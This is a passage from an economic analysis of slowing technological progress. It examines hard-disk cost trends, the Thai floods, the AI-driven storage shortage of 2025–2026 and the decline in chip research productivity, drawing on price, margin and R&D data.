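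People also find it hard to put a price on something they have never used, and they lose nothing by answering carelessly. A blind test avoids some of these problems because people only have to say whether they notice the improvement. In blind tests, consumers struggled to tell 8K video from 4K. Deloitte knew this in 2021 but was still optimistic about 8K, because it expected shoppers to compare televisions mostly by size and pixel count rather than by the picture they would see at home. A blind test can understate what a product will sell for, since people sometimes pay for a specification that makes no difference to them, but for 8K the blind tests were a better guide than Deloitte's forecast.

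## Reading prices, sales and profits: the case of hard disks

The fourth check is to compare a product's prices, sales and profits with what each possible cause of a slowdown would produce. Market data show what people actually paid, while surveys and blind tests record what they notice or say they would pay. The table assumes that one cause acts alone.

| Cause | Price for a given performance | Quantity sold | Revenue | Profit margins | Premium on top models | Order backlogs |
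|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers are satisfied | Falls towards cost, then levels off | Levels off or falls | Falls | Shrink | Shrinks | None, and stock may pile up |
| Further gains cost too much | Falls slowly or stops falling | Grows if more people want the product | Steady or rising | Steady if firms compete | Stays high or grows | Short |
| Fewer competitors | Stays well above cost | Grows more slowly | Depends on elasticity | Grow | Could go either way | Short |
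| Supply shock | Jumps, then falls back | Drops, then recovers | Depends on elasticity | Grow for firms that can still produce | Could go either way | Long, then short again |
| Surge in demand | Rises | Rises as fast as factories allow | Rises sharply | Grow | Grows | Long |

Prices fall more slowly both when buyers are satisfied with what they have and when improvements become more expensive, so price alone can't distinguish the two. Revenue and margins are more helpful. If buyers lose interest, makers compete for fewer sales and their profits shrink, whereas revenue holds up if improvement gets more expensive but more people want the product. Order backlogs are less reliable, since they build up only while sellers keep prices too low to balance supply and demand, usually because of contracts.

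Sales lost to a rival product can look like saturation. When people replace hard disks with flash memory, which stores data on chips, disk makers lose sales even though those people may want more storage than ever.

### What an elasticity reveals

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a 1 percent change in price. For large changes, economists usually calculate it with logarithms:

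elasticity = ln(new quantity / old quantity) / ln(new price / old price)

Suppose the price of a terabyte falls by 30 percent and the industry's revenue stays flat. Revenue is price times quantity, so the number of terabytes sold must have risen by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which is a 43 percent increase. The price elasticity of demand is ln(1.43)/ln(0.7), or about −1. At that elasticity, an industry can cut prices for years without increasing its revenue. If the elasticity is closer to zero, each price cut reduces revenue.

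This calculation works only if demand did not shift, meaning that buyers would have bought the same amount as before at the old price. If the true elasticity were −0.5, the price cut alone would raise sales by about 20 percent. If new uses for storage raised demand by another 20 percent in the same period, sales would still rise by 43 percent and revenue would still be flat. An analyst who overlooked the new uses would conclude that buyers were twice as sensitive to price as they were. Sales and revenue would also be the same if the elasticity were −1.5 and demand had shrunk by 16 percent.

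To measure an elasticity, an analyst needs an event that changes supply but not demand. The 2011 floods in Thailand were such an event for hard disks, and they came shortly after the cost of disk storage had stopped falling as fast as before.

### The Kryder rate

The Kryder rate is the yearly percentage fall in the cost of storing a byte on disk. It is named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. David Rosenthal, an engineer who specialises in preserving digital data, wrote in *The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (DSHR's Blog, 2016) that the rate was 30 to 40 percent for about 30 years until 2010. At 35 percent a year, the cost of a terabyte falls to about one seventy-fifth of its original level after ten years, compared with about a third at 10 percent.

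The Kryder rate matters a great deal to libraries and archives. Suppose the yearly cost of keeping a collection is proportional to the current price of storage. If that price falls by a fraction r every year, the total cost of keeping the collection forever, ignoring interest, is the first year's cost divided by r. That is about three times the first year's cost at a rate of 35 percent and ten times at 10 percent. Rosenthal built a fuller model and found that the total rises steeply once the rate drops below about 20 percent.

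By 2014 it had already dropped that far. Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, plotted disk prices and found that the slowdown began in 2010. Rosenthal calculated that storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have if the old trend had continued. This figure may be too high, because Rosenthal's projections of the gap to 2020 make sense only if prices had been falling by about half each year, which is faster than 30 to 40 percent. If they had been falling by 35 percent a year, the gap in 2014 would have been roughly two- or threefold.

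Later prices confirm the slowdown. Backblaze, a backup company that buys disks in bulk and publishes what it pays, paid about 5 cents per gigabyte in 2013 and about half that in 2017, according to Rosenthal's reading of its chart. That is a fall of about 16 percent a year.

### Density and cost per byte

Kryder's law originally described density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. Kryder assumed that the cost of a byte falls in proportion as density rises. But DSHR's Blog's *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012) reports Daniel Rosenthal's finding that density accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in cost over the previous two decades.

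The rest probably came from larger production runs, better manufacturing and thinner profit margins. All three had reversed by 2012. Makers were selling fewer drives, the next recording technology was proving very hard to manufacture, and margins had jumped. If the cost of a byte had been falling by 35 percent a year and three-quarters of that came from density, losing the other savings would cut the rate to about 28 percent, provided density kept growing as fast as before. The actual rate fell much further, so density must have slowed too.

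In *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive* (2016), the science writer Brian Hayes questioned whether the slowdown needed explaining. He thought the earlier surge was the anomaly and that growth had returned to the pace of the 1970s and 1980s. Disk capacity had doubled every year between 1997 and 2002, and Hayes had replaced a 3-gigabyte drive with one of 120 gigabytes. At that pace, disks would have held close to a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) by 2016, but the largest common drives held 2 to 6 terabytes.

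Hayes attributed the surge to more sensitive read heads and to a new layout in which each magnetic region points up or down instead of lying flat. The new layout cannot have started the surge, because disks using it reached the market only in about 2005. But Hayes was right that 1997–2002 is a bad baseline, just as the late 1990s are for processors.

The longer record still shows a slowdown. Hayes calculated that density had risen ten-millionfold in 50 years, an average of 38 percent a year. Without five years of annual doubling, the average for the other 45 is about 32 percent. The biggest drives grew from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 44 in 2026, or 16 percent a year, and some of that growth came from fitting more disks into each drive. At the 50-year average, they would have reached about 250 terabytes by 2026. Hayes expected petabyte drives in about 15 years if that average held, though with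 wide error bars.

### Half-empty disks

Rosenthal at first blamed weak demand for the slowdown in hard disks. DSHR's Blog (2010) compares disks with processors. It says that clock speeds had stopped rising because faster clocks no longer made money, and that there were no strong technical barriers. But the record of clock speeds shows that heat was a serious barrier, so the comparison supports the argument less than Rosenthal thought.

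The evidence about disks themselves came from a talk by Dave Anderson of Seagate at a Library of Congress workshop in 2009. The standard desktop drive then held 2 terabytes, and Anderson expected that to rise to 4 and then 8. Seagate saw no technical obstacle to an 8-terabyte drive by about 2013, but no way to make money selling one for $100. Rosenthal gave two reasons for this. Disks had once been nearly always full but now rarely filled up, and 2 terabytes was already more than almost any consumer needed. Laptops were also replacing the desktop computers that used drives of this size. Rosenthal predicted that the cost per byte would level off or even rise for some years.

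Hayes's own disk seems to support this. In 2002 Hayes doubted that an ordinary person would ever fill a terabyte. Fourteen years later, everything Hayes had collected took up about half of a terabyte drive. Some people needed far more storage. One reader who filmed industrial sites used 200 gigabytes for a single day's work, and another had worked for a television network that used about a terabyte a day.

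Streaming also reduced the demand for disks at home. If a million people each keep a 3-gigabyte film, the copies take up 3 petabytes. Netflix could in principle serve them all from one copy. In practice it kept copies in hundreds of locations, on machines that held just under 300 terabytes each, but this still took far less space than a copy in every home. People still wanted to watch films, but streaming let them do so with fewer disks, which shifts the demand curve for disks inwards.

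Meanwhile, demand was growing in data centres. Hayes quotes Google's estimate that YouTube alone needed more than a petabyte of new storage every day. Anderson's talk described consumers with more capacity than they could use, but it also suggested that machine-room operators were eager for more. Seagate had considered selling an especially durable drive for archives, which customers did not want because it made more sense to replace old drives with bigger ones.

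Boing Boing (2016) summed up Hayes's essay as saying that people did not need much more storage for now. This leaves out half of the argument, since Hayes also observed that there had been no comparable innovation in disk technology since the surge.

### Why heat-assisted recording was late

The demand argument assumed that an 8-terabyte drive was technically easy because heat-assisted magnetic recording was ready. It was not. A disk stores each bit in a group of tiny magnetic grains, and random heat can flip a grain's magnetisation. The average time before this happens is roughly

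t = t₀ × e^(KV/kT)

where t₀ is about a billionth of a second, V is the grain's volume, K is the energy per unit of volume that it takes to reverse the magnetisation, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. If KV is 40 times kT, a grain keeps its magnetisation for about seven years. Halving the grain's volume reduces this to about half a second.

Engineers can compensate with a material that has a higher K, but then the recording head's magnetic field is too weak to write on it. Heat-assisted recording solves this by using a laser to heat the spot briefly so that the head can write. The spot then cools and becomes stable again. Conventional recording was nearing what this report calls a limit of an approach, and the laser offered a way past it.

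Getting the laser into a product took much longer than Seagate expected. Its 2008 roadmap scheduled heat-assisted drives for 2009 and drives that gave each bit its own magnetic island for 2013. By 2016 the industry's roadmap had moved these dates to 2017 and 2021. By then Rosenthal put more weight on technology as a cause of the slowdown than in 2010, and argued that the cost of turning a laboratory demonstration into a mass-produced product rises exponentially near physical limits.

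Drives of 8 and 10 terabytes appeared by 2016, without the laser. As with the ferrite heads that Christensen studied, engineers got more out of the old method than they had expected. But the drives came several years later than Anderson had suggested and were not yet widely available. The delay makes it unlikely that a lack of buyers was the only reason consumers couldn't get a cheap 8-terabyte disk sooner.

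Weak demand could have contributed to the delay by giving makers less reason to spend. But a company that had lost interest in a technology would be unlikely to keep promising it for the following year. The main limit on disks in the 2010s was probably cost. Laser recording worked in the laboratory, but the prices buyers were paying did not justify the expense of making it reliable and cheap enough to sell.

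### Mergers

In early 2011, the number of disk makers was about to fall from five to three. Western Digital was buying Hitachi's disk business and Seagate was buying Samsung's. The deals would leave Western Digital with about 48 percent of the market, Seagate with about 40 percent and Toshiba with at most 12 percent. *Disk Drive Mergers vs. Kryder's Law* (DSHR's Blog, 2011) argues that the mergers would slow the fall in cost per byte because the remaining firms would charge more.

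The mergers cannot have started the slowdown, which began the year before. They were also partly a result of the technical problem. Rosenthal thought the unexpectedly high cost of the next recording technology was one reason for them, since a bigger company can spread that cost over more drives. Physical difficulty and weak competition were therefore not independent causes.

Competition also continued. In 2016 Toshiba, which Rosenthal had expected to go out of business, had 21 percent of the market, compared with 42 percent for Western Digital and 37 percent for Seagate. By then, profits at Western Digital and Seagate were falling. Mergers may have kept prices higher than they would otherwise have been, but they had not given the makers lasting high profits.

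### The Thai floods

In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed about 40 percent of the world's capacity for making disks, according to Rosenthal. Thailand was not a large buyer of disks, so demand hardly changed. Prices nearly doubled immediately and then fell slowly as factories recovered.

This gives an estimate of the elasticity. If sales fell by 40 percent and the price doubled, it was ln(0.6)/ln(2), or about −0.7. If supply nearly halved, as Rosenthal says elsewhere, it was about −1. Both figures are rough because shops and computer makers had disks in stock and the loss of capacity is not the same as a fall in sales. Buyers could also wait if they expected prices to fall again, so they might have responded less to a permanent price rise.

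The floods show that many people would pay nearly twice as much rather than go without a disk. But this measures how much they value having storage, not how much they value having more of it. Someone with a half-empty terabyte drive might pay double to replace it if it broke, but refuse to pay anything extra for 2 terabytes.

The shock also made the slowdown harder to diagnose. It was already under way when the floods happened, but one reader suggested to Hayes that the floods explained why disks had fallen behind the old trend. The floods also raised profits. When its operating margin reached 29 percent in late 2025, Seagate said in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the margin had last been that high in fiscal 2012, which included the floods.

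### Can prices fall quickly during a shortage?

Press articles in the 2010s often said both that storage was getting cheaper very quickly and that demand for it greatly exceeded supply. Rosenthal argued that both cannot be true. If buyers want more disks than makers can supply, the price should rise until some buyers give up.

The argument concerns a shortage, not growth in demand. Even when demand grows quickly, prices can fall if supply grows faster, as it did for most of the disk's history. Rosenthal traced the confusion between the two to forecasts from the research firm IDC, which estimated that the world generated 3.5 zettabytes (3.5 billion terabytes) of data in 2013 and would generate 40 zettabytes a year by 2020. Writers compared these totals with the much smaller capacity of the disks and chips that factories produced, and called the difference unmet demand. But people never intended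 to keep much of this data. For example, a security camera that records over its own footage every day needs very little storage for the large amount of data it generates.

Company accounts support Rosenthal. In 2016, revenue and profits at Seagate and Western Digital were flat or falling, which would be surprising if they had more customers than they could serve. Rosenthal saw them as mature companies whose technology was getting harder to improve. He may be right, but falling profits fit the table's row for satisfied buyers at least as well. Flash memory was another likely cause, since it had already replaced disks in about a quarter of new laptops.

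If the price per byte fell by 16 percent a year and revenue was flat, the makers must have sold about 19 percent more bytes each year. Buyers still wanted more storage, but only at lower prices.

Events in 2026 also support the argument, but they show that prices can take time to respond. By January, Western Digital had sold almost all of its output for the year, yet its price per terabyte had risen only slightly, according to the earnings call summary in StatementDog's *威騰電子 (WDC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. By the September quarter, the price was 28 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Yilong Bao's *西部数据电话会*. Long contracts had delayed the increase. Stable or even slowly falling prices are therefore weak evidence against a shortage if they last a few months, but good evidence if they last several years.

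### Tape

Magnetic tape is a useful comparison because it has much more room to improve. In 2016 disks stored about 1,000 gigabits per square inch, while the industry expected tape to reach only about 50 by 2022. From there, tape's density could double more than four times before its bits were as small as those on disks in 2016. If physical room to improve were enough for a technology to succeed, tape should have been the better investment.

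The market for tape was small, however. Customers bought just under 20 million cartridges of the main type in 2015, compared with more than 350 million disk drives from the two largest makers. Each kind of tape effectively had one supplier, which worried buyers. Tape is also slow to search, which had become a bigger drawback as researchers increasingly wanted to analyse whole archives instead of retrieving a few files. Rosenthal thought that tape had a far more credible roadmap than disks but was rapidly becoming less important.

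A product that is inconvenient in ways that higher density cannot fix will not attract many buyers, even if it has more easy improvements left to make. Disks, by contrast, had a large market but were much closer to the limit of their approach.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Demand for disks returned when cloud providers and AI companies needed far more space for their data. By June 2026, contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row, by a larger amount each time, according to a Nikkei report in TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026). Makers were supplying data centres first, so ordinary drives ran short as well. In September, *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that both disks and flash drives had doubled in price.

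Seagate's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the company shipped 218 exabytes (218 million terabytes) in the June quarter, 34 percent more than a year earlier. Dividing revenue and production costs by the amount shipped separates price from cost and gives the figures below. The revenue and cost data come from Seagate's *Fiscal Q4 2026 Highlights* (2026) and, for the September quarter, from Bao's *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%* (2026).

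| Seagate, per terabyte shipped | June quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15.0 | $16.6 | $19.2 |
| Production cost | $9.4 | $7.9 | $8.2 |
| Gross profit | $5.6 | $8.7 | $11.0 |

Over the year to June 2026, Seagate's price per terabyte rose by about 11 percent while its production cost per terabyte fell by 16 percent. If Seagate had kept the same profit margin, the price would also have fallen by 16 percent. An analyst who looked only at prices would have concluded that disk technology was getting worse.

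Over this period, the price rose 11 percent and the quantity rose 34 percent, so the elasticity formula gives about +3, as if higher prices made people buy more. The obvious explanation is that demand shifted. If the true elasticity was −1, demand at a given price must have grown by about 48 percent, as much as Seagate's revenue did.

The hard disk market showed most of the table's signs of a surge in demand. Seagate's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 37.4 percent to 52.3 percent. When Seagate produced more than it had planned, customers usually paid above the contract price for the extra output. Much of Western Digital's growth came from higher prices. Its revenue in the September quarter was 55 percent higher than a year earlier and its price per terabyte was 28 percent higher, which implies that it shipped about 21 percent more storage. Compton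 (2026), in *Western Digital Earnings*, likewise attributed the company's record earnings to pricing and noted that volume growth had slowed.

The long-term orders were not quite as firm as they sounded. In July 2026, Seagate said it had allocated the vast majority of its data-centre capacity into 2028 under long-term agreements, and by October some of these ran to 2030. But the contracts that fixed prices and exact models covered only 2027. A customer that has reserved capacity without agreeing a price can more easily back out if the boom ends.

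Supply problems also raised prices. Makers fill large drives with helium, which creates less drag than air, and Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, attributed part of the rise to disruption at helium plants in the Middle East. The retail prices that Loynds and Shanklin describe rose far more than Seagate's average, probably because big customers had contracts and ordinary buyers had to compete for what was left.

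The makers' own decisions also limited supply. Seagate had held the number of drives it makes steady since the last downturn, and both Seagate and Western Digital said they would meet demand with denser disks instead of more drives. In a market with many competitors, profits this high would normally attract new capacity, so the high margins may partly reflect weak competition as well as strong demand. Toshiba, however, did announce a 60-billion-yen expansion in October 2026 that was meant to double its output.

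### Density and cost since demand returned

Density and production cost improved at about the same pace in the first year of the boom. Seagate shipped 34 percent more storage capacity with no increase in the number of drives, so the average drive held about a third more data. Much of this increase came from putting more disks in each drive. The number of disks grew by 15 to 20 percent over the financial year, so the data on each disk grew by roughly 12 to 17 percent. That growth in density would explain between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the fall in production cost, close to the three-quarters that Daniel Rosenthal found for earlier decades.

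Density then rose faster than cost fell. An analyst on Seagate's October call said that the yearly fall in cost per terabyte had slowed from 15 percent to mid-single digits, as Bao reports in *希捷电话会* (2026). The finance chief replied that the company's own components were still getting cheaper as planned, but parts from outside suppliers had become more expensive. Drives contain memory chips, for example, which were in short supply during the same boom. The recording technology was therefore still improving even though the cost per byte was falling much more slowly and the price was rising quickly.

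Heat-assisted recording had also finally reached large-scale production. It accounted for about 40 percent of Seagate's data-centre capacity by June 2026, and Western Digital planned to ship its first such drives in volume in 2027. Seagate's largest model held up to 44 terabytes, and the company expected to send customers 50-terabyte drives for testing in late 2027. In the laboratory, Seagate had stored 8 terabytes on a single disk, twice as much as in its newest product, so a different approach could clearly pass the old limit.

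But strong demand had not brought back the old rate of improvement. Production cost fell by 16 percent in the year to June 2026, the same pace at which the prices Backblaze paid fell between 2013 and 2017, when demand was much weaker. The match is partly luck, because the first figure is a maker's cost and the second is a buyer's price. Still, if weak demand had been the main cause of the slowdown, we would expect faster progress now. Seagate's roadmap goes from 3 terabytes per disk to 4 and then 5, so each step is a smaller percentage gain than the last. Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, doubted that denser disks alone would meet demand in 2029.

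This is evidence for a physical obstacle, but the demand explanation has not been fully tested. Seagate's spending on product development rose by only 4 percent in fiscal 2026, to $755 million, while revenue rose by 34 percent. Seagate said its researchers had enough money and it saw no need to spend much more. Renewed demand has so far raised the makers' profits far more than their research spending. Even if spending increases, the results may take years to appear, since heat-assisted drives reached customers in large numbers more than 15 years after Seagate first expected to sell them.

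## Comparing research spending with results: the case of chip manufacturing

The fifth check is whether research effort fell or became less effective. Progress equals effort times productivity, so an analyst who knows how progress and effort changed can work out how productivity changed.

Suppose a metric used to improve by 40 percent a year and now improves by 15 percent, which is 0.375 times the old rate. If research effort rose 1.5-fold over the same period, research productivity fell to 0.375/1.5, or a quarter of its old level. If effort instead fell to 0.375 of its old level, productivity did not change.

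| Effort, relative to before | Productivity, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.375 | 1 |

When effort and productivity both fall, as in the third row, logarithms can be used to divide the slowdown between them. Here ln(0.5)/ln(0.375) is about 0.71, so lower effort accounts for about 71 percent of the slowdown and lower productivity for the rest.

Firms set their research budgets partly according to how well research is working, so it can be a serious mistake to read the top row as a physical obstacle and the bottom row as weak demand.

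### Measuring the effort behind Moore's law

The best-known use of this check is on chip density. Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired.

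Many of these firms also did research that had little to do with chip density. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent by 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several ways of deciding which research to count.

In its main estimate, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. It assumes that transistor density grew by a steady 35 percent a year, which with continuous compounding means doubling every two years. On that assumption, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

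| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Each firm's budget, weighted by the semiconductor share of its patents | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Broad count, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% |

The Intel figure can mislead because it follows a single successful company. In 1971 Intel was a small start-up with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, so most of the increase in its budget reflects its own growth.

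Undercounting research in the early years would exaggerate the fall in productivity, so Bloom and colleagues included once-important firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Ideas borrowed from other fields, by contrast, make chip research look more productive than it is, so they can't explain the decline.

Researchers may also increasingly duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues test this by raising effort to the power of 3/4, so that doubling the number of researchers yields less than twice as many ideas. The 18-fold increase in effort then counts as roughly ninefold, which still leaves a large fall in productivity.

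Density would have doubled about 21 times over this period, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. The trend could last for decades because the industry kept growing fast enough to pay for the extra effort. If productivity depends on the density already reached, as in the usual version of this model, freezing effort in 2014 would have cut density growth from 35 percent a year to about 21 percent after ten years. The only change an analyst would then find is that budgets had stopped rising, since effort would not have fallen and difficulty would not have suddenly increased.

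Research also takes time to produce results. If the delay is five years and effort grows by 6.8 percent a year, this year's effort is about 40 percent higher than the effort behind this year's progress. The delay hardly affects the long-run trend in productivity. After a sudden change in budgets, however, productivity can seem to jump or collapse only because current spending is matched with the results of earlier spending.

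Bloom and colleagues assumed that density growth had stayed constant, so they did not study a slowdown. They note that any slowing would make the fall in research productivity larger. But their figures end in 2014, and density growth slowed most clearly after 2020. To explain that slowdown, an analyst would need the same measure of research effort for the later years.

### Objections to the study

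Equitable Growth has objected to the use of percentage growth as the measure. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. That is the right question for anyone trying to explain why a percentage rate has dropped.

A second objection is that density measures too little of what chip researchers achieve. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, Kressel, an investor at Warburg Pincus, argues that computing systems keep improving in other ways. Engineers stack the layers of a chip more cleverly, place memory closer to logic and replace copper connections with optical ones. If a growing share of research money goes to such work, productivity in raising density has fallen by less than the main estimate implies. The patent weights correct for this only partly, because a semiconductor patent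 may have nothing to do with density.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a more fundamental criticism in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first published as a working paper in 2025. Research produces ideas and ideas produce growth, and they argue that Bloom and colleagues treated these two steps as one. Disappointing growth could come from a problem in either step, so weak demand can look like a fall in research productivity. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives a hypothetical example. If scientists bred better seeds every year but farmers did not buy them, crop yields would stagnate and seed research would look unproductive.

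Fort and colleagues linked American patents to the records of almost all private employers in the United States, from 1977 to 2021, and examined each step separately:

- Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level.
- A firm that spent 10 percent more on research obtained about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6 percent more in the 2010s.
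- After allowing for research spending, they found a clear long-term decline in patenting in only 2 of 18 tests.
- The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken.

The decline was in the part of firms' growth that their own patents did not explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out.

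Dividing research spending by consumer prices instead of wages does not explain the disagreement. Graduates' pay has generally risen faster than prices, so dividing by wages would show a smaller rise in effort and an even bigger rise in patents per researcher.

The choice to measure results by patents matters more, because patents don't all represent the same amount of progress. If doubling chip density once took 100 patented inventions and now takes 1,000, patents per researcher can rise while the density gained per researcher falls. Fort and colleagues also count only patents with an American owner, which leaves out most of the work of Samsung and TSMC. Manufacturers held most of the patents in their data in the 1970s but less than a third by the 2010s. Among publicly traded firms, patents per research dollar were slightly lower at the end of the period than at the start.

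On chips, the two studies are compatible. Fort and colleagues accept that returns can diminish within a maturing field while basic research opens new fields. They cite the industry results of Bloom and colleagues as consistent with this. Inventors as a whole may be as productive as ever even though doubling the density of a chip has become much harder.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds that research in American manufacturing became more effective between 1976 and 2018, but that its results also became obsolete sooner as technological rivalry increased. Because of this appropriability problem, a firm may have plenty of good ideas and willing customers and still see little lasting benefit from its research.

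### Fewer opportunities or bigger markets

Economists had a similar argument in the 1990s. *Research Productivity and Patent Quality* (Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2002) reports that by 1990 the United States produced only 55 percent as many patents per scientist or engineer as in 1970. The decline was even steeper in Europe, and it looked as if inventors were running out of things to invent.

Kortum (1993), in *Equilibrium R&D and the patent-R&D ratio*, weighed this against two other explanations. Inventors might be patenting a smaller share of their inventions, or larger markets might have made each patent more valuable, which would justify more effort to get one. Kortum concluded that a fall in that share had to be part of the explanation. But research managers did not report such a fall, so Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, looked for an explanation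 that didn't depend on it.

In the 1994 model, researchers search at random for better ways to make a product and can patent only a technique that beats all earlier ones. If they have already tried 99 techniques, the next has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far. After 999 tries, the chance is 1 in 1,000. So they have to search faster and faster to keep finding improvements at the same pace. They can afford to because a growing economy makes each improvement worth more.

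If the population in this model stops growing, people eventually give up research, even though better techniques remain to be found. Demand and difficulty cause the halt together, because rising difficulty makes progress depend on a growing market, and the market is no longer growing.

### How a firm's budget can disguise the cause

Lanjouw and Schankerman set out a simple model of how firms choose their research budgets. In slightly simplified notation, a firm that spends R on research gets

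N = k × R^β

inventions. Here k measures how rich its opportunities are, and β lies between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar yields less than the last. Each invention is worth v, which depends on the size of the market, the quality of the invention and how much of its value the firm can keep. The firm chooses R to make v × N − R as large as possible, so it keeps spending until one more dollar of research would bring in only one more dollar. At that point

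N / R = 1 / (β × v)

The left side is the usual measure of research productivity, and k does not appear on the right. When opportunities get worse, the firm drops its least promising projects until the average return on the rest is as high as before.

The table shows an example with β at 0.5 and spending in millions of dollars. At first, each invention is worth $2 million and k is 10.

| Situation | Research spending | Inventions | Inventions per $1 million |
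|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | 100 | 1 |
| Opportunities half as rich | $25 million | 25 | 1 |
| Inventions worth half as much | $25 million | 50 | 2 |
| Inventions worth twice as much | $400 million | 200 | 0.5 |

Poorer opportunities and weaker demand both cut research spending to a quarter of its former level, so one cannot tell from a smaller budget which is responsible. Measured productivity does differ between the two cases, but unexpectedly, it stays the same when opportunities get worse and doubles when demand weakens. It halves when demand strengthens, even though the technology has become no harder to improve.

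Under the model, if effort in the earlier example fell to 0.375 of its old level and productivity stayed the same, the cause was poorer opportunities, even though the drop in effort seems to suggest weak demand. If effort instead rose 1.5-fold and productivity fell to a quarter of its old level, inventions became four times as valuable while opportunities fell to about 30 percent of their former richness, so progress slowed despite much stronger demand.

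The same calculation changes the interpretation of the 18-fold fall in Bloom and colleagues' study. If β is 0.5, opportunities became only about four times poorer, and the rest of the fall came from spending more to meet growing demand. This value is only an illustration, and real companies adjust their budgets slowly and partly in response to their rivals. Still, diminishing returns to a bigger effort could account for a large part of what looks like the exhaustion of opportunities.

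Lanjouw and Schankerman also checked whether patents had become better as they became scarcer. They estimated the quality of each patent from the number of claims it made, the number of countries in which its owner sought protection, the earlier patents it cited and the later patents that cited it. They then calculated quality-adjusted patents per research dollar for American manufacturers from 1980 to 1993:

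- In chemicals, a 20 percent decline shrank to 7 percent.
- In mechanical engineering, a 40 percent decline shrank to 29 percent.
- In drugs, the adjustment made almost no difference to a decline of about 50 percent.
- In electronics, patents per dollar had risen by 20 percent, and the adjustment more than doubled the increase.

Lanjouw and Schankerman (1999), in *The Quality of Ideas*, also found that quality explained much of the overall decline. Their 2004 version, *Patent Quality and Research Productivity*, reports that firms with better patents and stronger demand produced fewer patents per research dollar, as the model predicts. In the 2002 version, they found no sign of exhaustion within firms after accounting for the level of research spending. However, the links with quality and demand held only when they compared different firms, not when they followed the same firm over time. Because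 a slowdown is a change over time, this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Research spending depends on both demand and difficulty, so comparing it with results can't separate the two without the earlier checks. The distance to a physical limit and viewers' ability to see more pixels don't depend on research budgets. If budgets are shrinking while buyers still pay a high premium for the best model, further gains have probably become too expensive. If the premium has disappeared and engineers know of cheap improvements that nobody is funding, weak demand is more likely.

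### Rising factory costs and fewer makers

In chip manufacturing, demand and difficulty also affect each other through the cost of factories. A factory for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion in 2017, and designing that generation and getting it into production cost roughly as much again, according to Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018). The published version of the paper reports that the cost of a leading-edge factory had risen by 11 percent a year for 25 years, mostly because of the machines that print the circuits. The combined cost of the factory and developing the process rose by 13 percent a year from 2001 to 2014. Chipmakers joke that the cost doubles every four years, which would be 19 percent a year, somewhat faster than either of these rates.

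The market for chips grew by only about 5 percent a year from 1996 to 2016. If every maker had kept its share, the cost of a factory would have grown about 8 percent a year faster than each maker's sales. But most makers dropped out, and the number with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. If all the makers had been the same size, each survivor's share of the market would have risen by 14 percent a year, which together with market growth would have more than covered the rising costs.

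Intel could not benefit in this way because it already had a dominant market share. Its fixed costs rose from 60 percent of its variable costs to more than 100 percent within about a decade. This happened even though Intel was introducing new generations less often, which should have reduced its spending on factories.

GlobalFoundries stopped competing at the leading edge in 2018, when it ended development of its 7 nm generation. In the published version of their paper, Thompson and Spanuth estimate the industry's yearly revenue from leading-edge chips at perhaps 30 percent of $343 billion, or about $100 billion. If a new generation cost $14 billion to develop and build, a maker with half of those sales would spend 28 percent of one year's revenue on it, while a maker with 5 percent would need almost three years' revenue. The same improvement can be a good investment for one company and too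 expensive for another, even though both face the same physics and the same buyers.

A smaller maker's exit is weak evidence that customers have lost interest. AMD, a major customer of GlobalFoundries, had TSMC make its 7 nm processors rather than settle for the older generation. If most customers had stayed with older chips, weak demand would have been a better explanation.

Thompson and Spanuth projected that, if trends continued, consolidation would reach its limit at some point between 2026 and 2032, when the leading edge would support only one maker and a single new factory would cost as much as the whole industry earned in a year. They expected that makers would instead have to slow the introduction of new generations before then.

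Equipment suppliers, chipmakers and their customers long used a shared roadmap to plan research years before anyone needed the results. The last edition came out in 2015, according to *Economics after Moore's Law*, an essay on the blog Soft Machines, which attributes the roadmap's end partly to the industry's concentration in fewer companies. Such coordination makes research more productive, so losing it could make progress harder even if the physical obstacles stayed the same.

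### Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

Makers can afford expensive factories if each new generation makes transistors cheaper. A factory makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips, so

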